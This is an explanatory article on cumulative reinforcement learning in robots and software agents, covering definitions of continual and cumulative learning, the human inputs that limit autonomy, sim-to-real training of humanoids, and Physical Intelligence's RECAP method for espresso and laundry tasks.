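# Cumulative reinforcement learning in robots and software agents, and how far it is from autonomy

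## What cumulative reinforcement learning is, and how a skill differs from autonomy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting, receiving a numerical reward that reflects how well things went, and shifting towards behaviour that brought higher rewards. Cumulative reinforcement learning extends this process to many tasks, and requires that each new skill builds on earlier ones and that the program retains those earlier skills. Researchers pursue it in robots, which act through motors, and in software agents, which act by writing code or operating other programs.

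Most of the field's famous results are not cumulative. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe a "train-then-fix" habit in the field's landmark results. AlphaGo, for example, learned before its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol and competed with its behaviour fixed. Building a machine that keeps adding skills without human supervision is much harder. Adding skills and working unsupervised are separate achievements, so they need separate definitions.

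### One robot task in the terms of reinforcement learning

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a two-armed robot at the company Physical Intelligence to make double espressos on a commercial machine. The robot picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee), grinds beans into it, tamps them, locks it into the machine, brings a cup, extracts the shot and serves it. An attempt succeeds if the robot does all of this within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as a spill.

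At each moment, the robot's observation consists of images from three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist, and the positions of its joints and grippers. The robot acts 50 times a second, and each action is a set of joint and gripper commands. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, written π(a | o), which is the probability of action a given observation o. Here the policy is a large neural network, and learning means changing its weights.

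Training changes the policy using a number called the reward. Amin and colleagues give a reward of −1 for every step that passes, 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded, and a large penalty if it failed. The return is the sum of rewards over the whole attempt. A successful espresso that takes 6,000 steps has a return of about −6,000, and one that takes 5,000 steps has a return of about −5,000, so a policy that maximises return completes the task quickly.

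This reward contains almost no information until the very end, when a person judges the coffee. Which of several thousand movements deserved the credit? The value function helps to answer that. It is a second network that predicts, from the current observation, the return still to come, which for this reward is minus the number of steps left before success, or something far lower if failure looms. Suppose it predicts −3,000, and one second (50 steps) later it predicts −2,900. The robot paid 50 in step costs and gained 100 in prospects, so that second was 50 better than expected. Had the portafilter slipped and the prediction dropped to −3,600, the same sum would give −650. This difference is the advantage:

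advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards − value before

Training makes actions with a high advantage more likely. (The real system rescales its values to lie between −1 and 0, which leaves the logic alone.)

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a classifier for each task that examines the scene and gives a reward only when the task is complete, so the policy in effect maximises its chance of success. In both designs a person chose the reward, and the robot will pursue it whether or not it captures everything that person wanted.

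### Demonstrations and vision-language-action models

A robot that began with random movements would almost never produce an espresso, and without a success there would be nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore usually start with imitation. A person steers the robot through the task, often by remote control, and the network learns, without any reward, to output the action the person took in each situation.

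Amin and colleagues point to two familiar limits of this method. First, errors compound. A small slip takes the gripper to a position the demonstrations didn't cover, where the network's predictions are poor, so the next slip is larger. Second, the robot can at best match the operator, and it copies the operator's slowness too. Trial and reward can overcome both limits, because the robot learns from its own mistakes and can discover faster movements than the operator's.

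The espresso policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The developers built it by attaching an "action expert" of 860 million parameters, which generates the movements, to an existing image and text model with 4 billion parameters. When instructed to make an espresso, the model first writes out the next sub-task, such as picking up the cup, and then produces a short burst of movement for it. The developers initially trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and various robots.

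A VLA can attempt many tasks before it has practised any of them because it was trained on one large set of recordings that people had gathered beforehand. The network did not build on one task to learn the next, so this breadth is not accumulated skill, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Multi-task, continual, open-ended and cumulative learning

| Term | What qualifies | Must old skills survive? |
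|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | One learner handles several tasks, typically a set known in advance | The issue hardly arises while all tasks train together |
| Continual (often also "lifelong") | The best agents never stop learning | Not on the best-known formal definition |
| Open-ended | Something new keeps appearing, in the eyes of an observer | No |
| Cumulative | New learning uses old knowledge and adds to it | Yes, apart from sensible pruning |

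"Continual learning" once meant what people now tend to call cumulative learning. *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (Ring, 1994), the thesis that first posed the problem, described it as "learning ever more complicated skills by building on those skills already developed". *CHILD* (Ring, 1997) reported a program that carried its skills over to similar but harder tasks and learned those even faster.

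*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) treats every agent as searching through a set of fixed behaviours, which for a neural network might be all possible settings of its weights. After each new experience, a learning rule selects one behaviour from the set. A problem is continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents for it ever settles on one behaviour for good.

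Their example is a small grid world that hides ten different mazes, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 at each step that the active maze changes without notice. They ran two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for every action in every situation. One version kept its learning rate constant and the other shrank it to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more, a result the researchers themselves call unsurprising. (The field usually calls this setting multi-task reinforcement learning, and they treat it as a special case of their definition.)

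An agent can count as a continual learner without retaining what it learns. It may overwrite what it knew about one maze when the next appears, then relearn the first when it returns. Behdin and colleagues describe a commercial example, the code-completion system Cursor Tab, whose developers update it from users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. It came to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures measure a benefit of continual learning, but not whether the system retains what it learned in earlier updates.

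*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) raises two objections to Abel's definition. First, an agent could switch among a finite set of policies forever and never produce anything new. Second, if the same ten mazes keep coming back, a learner with a decent memory would master them all and have nothing left to learn, so the definition seems to assume that agents forget.

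Abel and colleagues partly answer the charge about memory by proving that whether a problem counts as continual depends on the set of behaviours the agent is measured against. The agent that has mastered ten mazes never settles if the set contains only strategies for single mazes, but it has settled if the set includes "recognise the maze, then run the right strategy". They add that limits on memory and computing constrain the choice of set in practice. That is reasonable for engineering, but it means "continual" describes an agent relative to its limits rather than what the agent has acquired.

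Sigaud and colleagues put novelty at the centre instead. In their definition, a process is open-ended to an observer if, at any time, it will still produce something that observer finds new. Such a process must generate an unlimited number of distinct things, but they need not be valuable. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that counting to ever higher numbers qualifies, unless the observer is demanding about what counts as new. They treat memory as an extra property and reserve the word "lifelong" for agents that do not forget, though many other authors use "lifelong" and "continual" interchangeably.

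In *Cumulative Learning*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2019) describe a cumulative learner as a single system that uses what it knows efficiently while learning new things, widens its abilities step by step, and does not damage existing skills. Its central feature is unification, which means that new information goes into a single body of knowledge. The learner must also forget some things, because a system that keeps everything eventually runs out of memory. Ideally, it has no separate training phase and does not need to be told when a new task begins. The boundary between tasks can be unclear, and they ask whether playing tennis against Rafael Nadal is a different task from playing against Roger Federer, and whether squash is different too.

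The espresso robot falls well short of that ideal. It learns in rounds, and Amin and colleagues keep the data from each round but start the next one from the original pre-trained network, not the improved one, to avoid drift. A more modest standard, useful for comparing real systems, is learning a sequence of tasks in which earlier skills last and make later ones easier.

### Three tests of cumulative learning

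That standard consists of retention, transfer and continuation. These parts resemble the conditions that Baker, New and colleagues (2023) developed in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* for a programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Their measures make these parts concrete.

Retention is how well a system keeps its old skills as it learns new ones. The tester measures performance on task A, lets the system learn task B, and measures A again. The second score divided by the first should be at least 1. If a robot's success rate at making espresso fell from 90% to 45% after a week of learning to do laundry, the ratio would be 0.5. Researchers call such a loss catastrophic forgetting.

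Skills transfer when they speed up the learning of new ones. Testing for transfer requires a comparison with a learner that lacks the earlier skills. A robot that masters ten tasks in a row has not shown transfer if ten untrained robots, each learning one task, would have learned them just as quickly. Baker and colleagues measure the head start that learning task A gives a system on task B before it practices B, and how efficiently the system learns B compared with an expert that trains on B alone.

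Continuation means that the process can go on. This requires that the network can still learn after long training (losing this ability is called loss of plasticity), that memory and computing stay within bounds, and that there is a supply of further tasks. No experiment can prove that the process will go on indefinitely because, as Sigaud and colleagues remark about open-ended agents, one would have to wait forever. A long run is evidence that the process can continue, though a later stall would refute it.

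A system that learns new tasks quickly does not necessarily keep what it learned. In one of Baker and colleagues' case studies, two versions of a system learned to classify household objects, one category after another, from images that a simulated robot had collected. The version built to learn quickly scored 3.40 on efficiency, where 1 equals the single-task expert, but −20.81 on retention, where zero means no loss. The other version scored 1.61 and −0.44. Neither showed much of a head start (1.00 and 1.01). The exact numbers do not carry over to robots that act, because the retention scores varied a lot between runs and the task was classification, not reinforcement learning. The distinction between fast learning and retention still applies to those robots.

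### Autonomy and the seven things people supply

A robot could pass all three tests with a team of engineers at its elbow. Sigaud and colleagues quote an older observation by the roboticist Juyang Weng and his co-authors, that a machine is traditionally not autonomous while it develops its skills, whereas a human is. Autonomy in this fuller sense means operation over long periods and changing conditions without people supplying goals, corrections, resets or repairs to the learning. The practical way to assess it is to list what people may be supplying:

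1. The goal, including what counts as done.
2. Demonstrations. Luo and colleagues typically store 20 to 30 per task.
3. Reward labels. People judge each espresso attempt; with a trained classifier they do much of the judging in advance.
4. Resets, which return the scene to a starting state so that the robot can try again.
5. Corrections, when an operator takes over in the middle of an attempt. Amin and colleagues find these good for fixing large mistakes and poor for subtle matters such as overall speed.
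6. Recovery from faults, such as a dropped part or a stalled arm.
7. The decision to retrain. In the train-then-fix pattern a policy degrades as joints wear or conditions shift, until it crosses a threshold that human experts set. Behdin and colleagues concede that scheduled retraining is a kind of adaptation too, and that it would count as the agent's own if the agent triggered it.

Dependence on the inputs in the list is not always a defect. Few people want a household robot that picks its own goals, and Sigaud and colleagues allow for "teachable" agents, which generate goals themselves but take suggestions from others. Some inputs can also be removed without removing the rest. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the human corrections with an automatic mechanism. On five of six tasks, its robot reached 100% success in no more training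 time than Luo's method with a person in the loop. This removes one input and most of another, but it doesn't show that the others can be removed.

Success rates measure little of a system's autonomy, even when they are called "autonomous". *ReF-HIL* (2026) defines its "autonomous success rate" as the share of attempts completed without human intervention, for policies that started from 20 human demonstrations per task and received human corrections during training. *Res-HIL* (2026) also starts from 20 demonstrations, adds human interventions, and reaches success rates of at least 88% on five tasks and 100% on three of them. These are good results about skill, but "autonomous success rate" covers only item 5, and only during the scored attempts.

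An invented example shows how far a skill can be from autonomy. A robot learns to plug a network cable into a router on a test bench. An engineer chooses the task and defines success as the latch clicking. An operator demonstrates the task 20 times, and a technician labels a few hundred images as "in" or "not in" to train a classifier. The robot then practices for two hours, and the operator takes over whenever the plug goes off target. In the evaluation, the robot makes 100 attempts without help and succeeds in 95. After every attempt the technician pulls the cable out and puts it back on its mark, and twice she has to retrieve it from under the bench. A month later the supplier switches to a stiffer cable, success drops to 60%, and the engineer decides to collect new data and train the robot again.

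All seven inputs appear in that story. The 95% figure is still accurate, but it covers only the period from when the technician lets go of the cable to when the latch clicks. If left alone on a Friday evening, the same robot would most likely plug the cable in once, correctly, and then have no further task until Monday.

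## Learning in simulation and moving the result to a robot

In the network-cable example, a technician had to put the cable back after every attempt. A physics simulator makes that job unnecessary, because software can return a simulated scene to its starting state in an instant. The simulator also holds the exact position of every object, so a short program can score each attempt, and a simulated robot that falls over breaks nothing. Developers can let a robot practise this way for the equivalent of years and then copy the finished policy to a physical machine. Roboticists call this sim-to-real transfer. (Here "transfer" means moving one skill from a simulated body to a real one. It does not mean that an old skill speeds up the learning of a new one.)

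### The method step by step

Walking is the standard example of a skill learned in simulation and moved to a robot. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company Figure describes how it trained its humanoid robot, Figure 02, to walk.

**Simulated copies.** Developers begin with a digital model of the robot and a simulator that computes what happens next. The course notes in Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* express this as a function:

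next state = f_sim(current state, command, e)

Here e stands for physical parameters such as mass. The sim-to-real gap is the mismatch between the simulator's function and the one reality follows, f_real. Graphics processors can simulate thousands of copies of the robot at once. If 4,000 copies ran in real time, one hour would yield about five and a half months of practice. The company Figure reports collecting years of data in a few hours.

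A reward for forward motion alone can produce a gait that works but looks nothing like a person's. Figure therefore designed a reward by hand that encouraged the simulated robot to match recordings of human walking, keep to the commanded speed, use little power, and stay upright when it was shoved or the terrain changed.

**Randomised physics.** Every copy gets slightly different physical properties, and the copies meet varied terrain, slips, trips and shoves. A single policy has to control them all. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

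J(π) = average, over values of e drawn from a chosen range, of the expected return of π under e

Roboticists call this domain randomisation.

**Policy-gradient updates.** The copies act with a little randomness, and the training program adjusts the network's weights in proportion to

average of [advantage × gradient of log π(a | o)]

The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely in situation o. The update moves the weights that way if the advantage is positive and the opposite way if it is negative. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, limits how far a single batch can shift the policy. The copies then gather fresh data with the improved policy, and the cycle repeats.

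Developers copy the trained weights to the physical robot without training them further, which is called "zero-shot" transfer. The robotics company Figure also runs a feedback loop on the robot, about a thousand times a second, to correct for differences between the real motors and the simulated ones.

### Why randomisation helps and what it costs

Atoms Frontier's *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid whose left ankle bushing has worn down by 0.2 mm after 1,200 hours of use. No simulator contains that exact ankle, but if training covered thousands of slightly different ankles, the worn one probably lies within their range, and the policy did not learn to depend on any single value. Jim Fan of NVIDIA, quoted in *Fifty Failures a Day*, describes training ten thousand robots in parallel so that the real world is just one more case.

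The policy with the best average performance over slippery and grippy floors is not the best policy for either, and will probably step more cautiously on a grippy floor than it needs to. Stanford's lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning* (2026) describes a common remedy. Developers first use PPO to train a "teacher" policy that receives facts only a simulator can supply, such as the exact friction and terrain. They then train a "student" policy to imitate the teacher using only the recent history of the robot's own joint and balance sensors. A foot that slides further than expected is evidence of a slippery floor, so the student can change its gait within moments, even though its weights stay fixed.

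This can make a model very robust. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data* describes a model from the company Skild AI that trained for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation and could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half. The model adapts but learns nothing lasting, because the robot's experiences don't change the model's weights.

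Randomisation also uses more computing, and people have to decide what to vary and by how much, so the range may leave out a condition they overlooked. Adding detail to the simulator does not always help. *Reticulating Splines*, argmin's notes from a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, cites an autonomous-driving paper in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more accurate one. According to the same notes, no one knows how accurate a simulator has to be.

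### Results in 2025 and 2026

Figure ran the same walking policy on ten robots without tuning it for each one, and all ten walked. This is good evidence that the policy tolerates differences between machines. The company published no fall rate or distance walked, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the walking is.

Skild AI moved from walking to soccer. In *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026), the company reports training a humanoid to play with scoring as the only objective. The policy played against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. It learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle without separate rewards for those skills. After 140 simulated years, Skild moved the policy to a physical robot.

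The single objective applies only to the last stage of training. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) explains that the policy first trained on dribbling and kicking drills, each with its own reward and a human movement to copy. Skild writes that the policy could barely walk in its first few simulated months, which is hard to reconcile with earlier dribbling drills unless the 140 years include them. The result is so far only a demonstration, because the company has not published match scores, success rates or its transfer method.

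*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much better numbers for a more useful task. A Unitree G1 humanoid has to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, guided by a camera on its head and another on its wrist. Training took place entirely in simulation, in two stages.

In the first stage, a scripted controller performed the task in about 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and the policy learned to imitate it. This produced roughly 650 hours of robot experience in about 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. Each episode varied the textures, lighting, camera positions, height of the supporting surface and position of the bowl, and added noise to the commands. Most of these changes affect appearance and layout, unlike the physical variations in Figure's training.

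With imitation, success in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, but was still 67% with 150,000. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this plateau to the policy having less information than the scripted controller. The controller read the bowl's exact position from the simulator and kept track of whether it was walking, reaching or closing the gripper. The policy saw only the current camera images and joint readings, so it had to guess when to stop walking and start grasping, and it tended to grasp too early and miss.

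The second stage was reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for fetching the bowl and 0 otherwise. The program reset eight simulated robots to exactly the same situation, let the policy act with some randomness, and compared the results:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. This calculation doesn't require a value function. A simulator can easily produce eight identical starts, which is impossible in a real kitchen.

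| | Simulation (100 trials) | Real robot (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67% | 56.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% |

The policy was trained without real-world data and tested in real scenes it had never encountered. It succeeded in 22 of 30 real trials (73.3%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 88% by the Clopper-Pearson method, which NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends for such counts. Reinforcement learning added only five successes in the 30 real trials, which could be chance. The gain in simulation is more certain. When the robot started within reach of the bowl, success in simulation barely changed (75% to 79%), so most of the improvement came in the switch from walking to grasping, which fits the explanation.

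A bowl is also an easy object to handle. Rayyan and colleagues note that MolmoBot, a tabletop policy also trained on simulated demonstrations, has a reported success rate of 100% on bowls and 66.8% on a varied set of objects. Their own version for many objects reached 62% in simulation. For the real robot, they report only that it fetched several kinds of object less robustly.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

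When Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, showed a video of a robot skipping down a sidewalk, he explained that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything" (Fortune, *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, 2025). Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, said more bluntly that "the floor doesn't do anything" (Understanding AI, *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*, 2026).

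Walking involves contact and friction, but the contact is between a foot of known shape and a surface that doesn't move, and most of the motion is that of the robot's own body, which the developers can measure. The same is true of dances and backflips. Figure's walking policy also relies on the robot's internal sensors, so differences between simulated and real images don't affect it.

Handling objects is hard to simulate because they move when the robot touches them and may also change shape. A pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water all respond differently to being picked up. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) gives the example of a hammer, for which the simulator has to get all the forces between hand and handle right. If friction is slightly wrong, training can reward a grip that works in simulation but slips in reality. He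 thinks current simulators can't reproduce ropes, half-full wine glasses or balloons well enough for training.

Handling also depends on how hard the robot presses. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) describes the classical way to make a robot write on a whiteboard. Engineers program the arm to act as if it were on a spring that is soft towards the board and stiff along it, so the pen neither skids nor breaks. A roboticist in the article says this kind of force control has not been widespread in machine learning. Soccer falls somewhere between walking and handling, because a ball is a regular object and a kick is brief.

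Rewards are a separate difficulty because random movements won't drive in a nail or make an espresso, so they won't earn a reward for success. Understanding AI recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer. Rewarding the hand only for success didn't work. Adding rewards for partial progress worked after 50 hours of training, but the hand hammered awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours and the hand's technique improved.

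Some researchers think that enough variety in simulation can overcome the gap for handling objects as well. Understanding AI reports on a project at the Allen Institute for AI that generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 environments. The resulting policy moved rigid objects on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers listed tight insertions, cloth, rope, food and fluids as open challenges. Most of the experts in the article were less optimistic about simulation than the project's co-supervisor, Ranjay Krishna. The roboticist Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that for dexterity, simulation "doesn't seem to work".

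### Simulated training and cumulative learning

A policy of this kind normally stops learning once it is on the robot, so it cannot forget anything and a perfect retention score would mean little. It is more informative to test whether skills survive from one training stage to the next. In FetchMan, the ability to grasp a bowl within reach survived the reinforcement learning stage, but this is limited evidence because that stage was more practice on the same task. Skild has not reported whether its soccer policy can still do the manipulation tasks that the underlying model, S1, could do.

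There is better evidence that earlier learning helps later learning. When Rayyan and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to the weaker policy, which was trained on only 5,000 demonstrations, success stayed near its starting value of 40% and peaked at 42%. They argue that a weak policy produces too many groups in which all eight attempts fail, which provide no information to learn from. This can't fully explain the result, because the policy for many objects also started near 40% and climbed to 62%, though it had been trained on 350,000 demonstrations and its reinforcement learning used twice as many groups per update.

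FetchMan also reuses an older skill directly, by sending speed and body-height commands to a walking controller that another team had already trained. Its policy therefore has to output only 15 commands instead of 29 joint torques. Because FetchMan never alters the walking controller, new training can't damage the walking skill, but the robot also can't learn to brace itself against a heavy object or widen its stance to reach further.

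The method falls short on continuation. Self-play supplies ever harder practice without a person choosing it, but only within one game and while the simulation runs. After deployment, any further learning requires engineers to change the simulator or the reward, train again and install the result. Simulation automates resets, scoring and recovery during training, but people have to build the simulator, design the reward and choose the ranges.

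### Vedder's case for rebuilding real scenes

Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that simulation will nevertheless prove decisive. He draws an analogy with language models, which first learned by imitating huge amounts of text. This made them fluent but prone to confident errors, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made them reliable. Robot models are still in the imitation phase. Developers now improve their reliability largely by having people correct the robot in situations where its own policy goes wrong, and Vedder thinks it untenable to do this for every new task. He expects reinforcement learning in simulations that reconstruct real scenes to take over, an approach he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real".

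FetchMan supports the order of his two stages, since reinforcement learning added 16 points, whereas tripling the demonstrations had added none. But its scenes were computer-generated rather than reconstructed, and its demonstrations came from a script rather than from large-scale recordings of people or robots.

The most direct evidence on reconstruction comes from World Labs, a company with a commercial interest in it. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes capturing a real task, rebuilding it in simulation and training policies there with no real-world training data. The company reports that robots then ran five tasks for an hour each without human intervention. They routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged and unplugged cables, moved test tubes, and picked single markers and pencils out of clutter. This would be an important result if others reproduced it, because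 sceptics say simulators can't handle objects like cords and cables. World Labs doesn't state how many attempts each hour contained or what share succeeded. It doesn't name the learning method either, so the result supports Vedder's claim about rebuilding scenes more than his claim about reinforcement learning.

World Labs also tested whether results in simulation predict results on a real robot. It ran each version of a policy through 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials of a task in which one arm hands a cube to another, and the versions that did better in simulation also did better on the robot. The company argues that a useful simulation must show where policies succeed and fail, rank them correctly and predict whether gains during training will carry over to the robot, but need not reproduce real success rates exactly. FetchMan shows that a correct ranking alone is not enough, because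 simulated scores can still give no sign that a policy will fail completely on the robot. Two variants, one with a different vision network and one that output absolute joint positions instead of changes in position, scored 42% and 45% in simulation. Both ranked below the main design, as they did in reality, but each failed all ten real attempts at the full task.

The comparison with language models also has a weakness. Lee points out that programming languages and formal proofs follow exact rules, so practice in a training environment is practice at the real task. Vedder's precedent therefore comes from fields with almost no sim-to-real gap, but the size of that gap is the point in dispute for robots. Setting up a photorealistic reconstruction of a scene also takes time, in some cases more than an hour according to NVIDIA. That is tolerable for one factory station but not for every kitchen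 a household robot might enter. A robot can avoid the reconstruction by practising on the real object, but then every attempt takes real time and a person or machine has to put the object back.

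## Improving a robot's policy from its own attempts

Robots can also improve by practising on real objects, although early systems needed a huge number of attempts. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained robot arms to grasp objects this way, and *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to several tasks. Both systems learned a Q-function, which predicts the return from taking a given action in a given situation. Newer methods start from a vision-language-action model that already succeeds some of the time because it has imitated people. Practice then only has to make an existing skill faster and more reliable, which can take a few hundred attempts.

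The espresso robot improved from its own attempts through a method that Amin and colleagues call RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". When they announced it in November 2025, they wrote that imitation easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time, but rarely one that succeeds every time. The robot's own attempts show where it goes wrong, but a policy that copied them would repeat the mistakes.

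RECAP works in rounds. In each round, the robot attempts the task many times, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct the robot. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The developers then train the value function on all the data they have for that task, use it to label the recorded actions as good or bad, and train the policy on the labeled actions.

### How RECAP scores each moment

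The reward is still −1 per step, with a large penalty for failure. The value function is smaller than the policy and receives the same camera images and instruction. It doesn't predict a single number. It divides the range of possible returns into 201 bins and gives each bin a probability. To train it, the developers take every moment of every recorded attempt, calculate the return that actually followed, and find the bin that return falls in. Training then minimises

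average of −log p(bin of the actual return | observation, instruction)

This makes the network give more probability to outcomes that occurred. The value of a situation is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that from scenes like the current one, the robot finished after another 500 steps nine times out of ten, for a return of −500, and otherwise failed, for a return of −10,000. The value is 0.9 × (−500) + 0.1 × (−10,000) = −1,450. The 10% risk of failure lowers the value more than the remaining steps do, so an action that removes the risk has a large advantage even if it takes a little longer.

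This also helps identify which action caused a failure. Amin and colleagues describe a robot that struggles to insert the portafilter into the machine because it earlier picked it up at a bad angle. If previous attempts with a crooked grasp tended to end late or badly, the value drops as soon as the robot makes such a grasp, and the grasp receives the low score.

As before, the advantage compares the value at two moments 50 steps apart. If the value rises from −600 to −500, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = +50. If it rises only to −580, the advantage is −50 − 580 + 600 = −30. The robot has still made progress, but more slowly than the value function expected. (During pre-training the calculation runs to the end of the attempt, which gives a noisier estimate but needs only one prediction from the value function.)

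These predictions describe the mixture of human operators and earlier versions of the policy that produced the data, not the new policy that the developers are about to train. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function that corrects for this would be better in principle, but they found their simpler estimate highly reliable.

### From scores to a better policy

RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and "negative" otherwise. If the threshold were +60, the +50 in the example would earn a negative label. The threshold is usually not zero, and Amin and colleagues generally set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered that share to about 10% because imitation had already produced a policy that was reliable but slow.

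The policy receives the label as extra text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it generates its movements. It then learns by ordinary imitation from all the data, good and bad. The objective is to minimise

average of [−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ)]

Here a is the recorded action, o the observation, ℓ the instruction and I the label. Both terms train the policy to predict the action, the first without the label as input and the second with it. α sets the balance between them. In practice, the developers hide the label at random 30% of the time instead of tuning α.

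The espresso policy generates its continuous movements by flow matching. The network receives a recorded movement blended with random noise and learns to predict how to get from the noise to the movement. This doesn't give an exact probability for an action, so the formula uses the prediction error in place of −log π. The policy-gradient updates that work for simulated walking are awkward here because they need the gradient of log π.

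When the robot goes to work, the developers always set the label to "positive". An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the recorded attempts contain two ways of gripping the portafilter:

| Grip | Share of recorded attempts | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 40% | 80% |
| Tilted | 60% | 10% |

Positive labels go to 32% of all grips through the square grip and to 6% through the tilted one. A network that has learned these proportions will, when given the positive label, choose the square grip 32/38 of the time, or 84%. Plain imitation would choose it 40% of the time. In general the new policy is

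π_new(a | o) ∝ π_data(a | o) × [π_data(a | positive, o) / π_data(a | o)]^β

With β = 1 this is the policy's output when it receives the positive label. With β = 2 the square grip would rise to 98%. Amin and colleagues mostly rely on the threshold to strengthen the effect, because a high β can make the robot move too aggressively. Reweighting of this kind has been proven not to make the policy worse than the data on average, but the proof requires correct advantages, and the value function only estimates them.

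The formula also implies that the label can't make a third, better grip much more likely if no recorded attempt contains it, because its starting probability is close to zero. New solutions therefore have to come from randomness in the policy or from a person. Amin and colleagues list this weak exploration among the method's limitations.

People contribute new solutions when they correct the robot. RECAP labels all corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that an expert's corrections are always good. The rest of the attempt keeps its calculated labels. Amin and colleagues also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, so the assumption isn't quite true. If an operator rescues a cup slowly, the positive label trains the policy to treat slow movement as good. The developers used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, partly because the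 robot was approaching the operators' speed and had become hard to correct.

### Results on laundry, espresso and boxes

Physical Intelligence ran the tests itself. Human raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, and the developers combined those judgements to label the attempt a success or a failure.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 attempts in each of two rounds, no corrections |
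| Fold varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections, in one round |
| Assemble a cardboard box | 600 seconds | 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds |

The developers compared the final policies with four earlier stages: two models pre-trained by imitation (π0.5 and π0.6), a version that also learned from advantage labels during pre-training, and that version after further training on demonstrations of the specific task. The last comparison is the most informative because the two policies differ only in the final one's added practice on the robot.

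On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Most of the remaining failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time.

Those figures imply that the robot mainly became faster. If halving the failure rate raised success from 80% to 90%, the success rate grew by only an eighth, so doubling throughput would also require the average attempt to take a little over half as long as before. This fits the reward, which penalizes every step. However, Amin and colleagues write in their announcement that the espresso success rate more than doubled. Both claims can't be true from the same starting point, because a robot that ends near 90% after halving its failures already succeeded about 80% of the time, and that rate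 can't double.

The task with T-shirts and shorts provides the clearest evidence of learning by trial and reward, because no one corrected the robot. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round. The second round mainly increased speed, and throughput rose by 50% over both rounds. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level.

Amin and colleagues also trained policies for the T-shirt task with two other learning methods, using the same data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) gives each recorded action a weight that grows with its advantage, so poor actions have almost no influence. Its policies succeeded reasonably often but were slow. PPO, the method that Figure and others use in simulation, needed a very tight limit on how far the policy could change, and performed poorly under that limit. RECAP had by far the highest throughput.

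The developers argue that the comparison slightly favours the other methods, since those could learn from better data that RECAP had helped to collect. But AWR and PPO both started from the model pre-trained without advantage labels, so some of RECAP's lead may come from its starting point. PPO also normally collects fresh attempts after every small update, which is quick in a simulator but very slow on a robot. The test shows that PPO is a poor choice for a fixed batch of robot data, but it doesn't show how well PPO works in general.

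In a separate experiment, the developers tried to remove one fault. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, this took no human corrections, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. RECAP can therefore remove a fault, but it isn't clear that it did so without help from operators.

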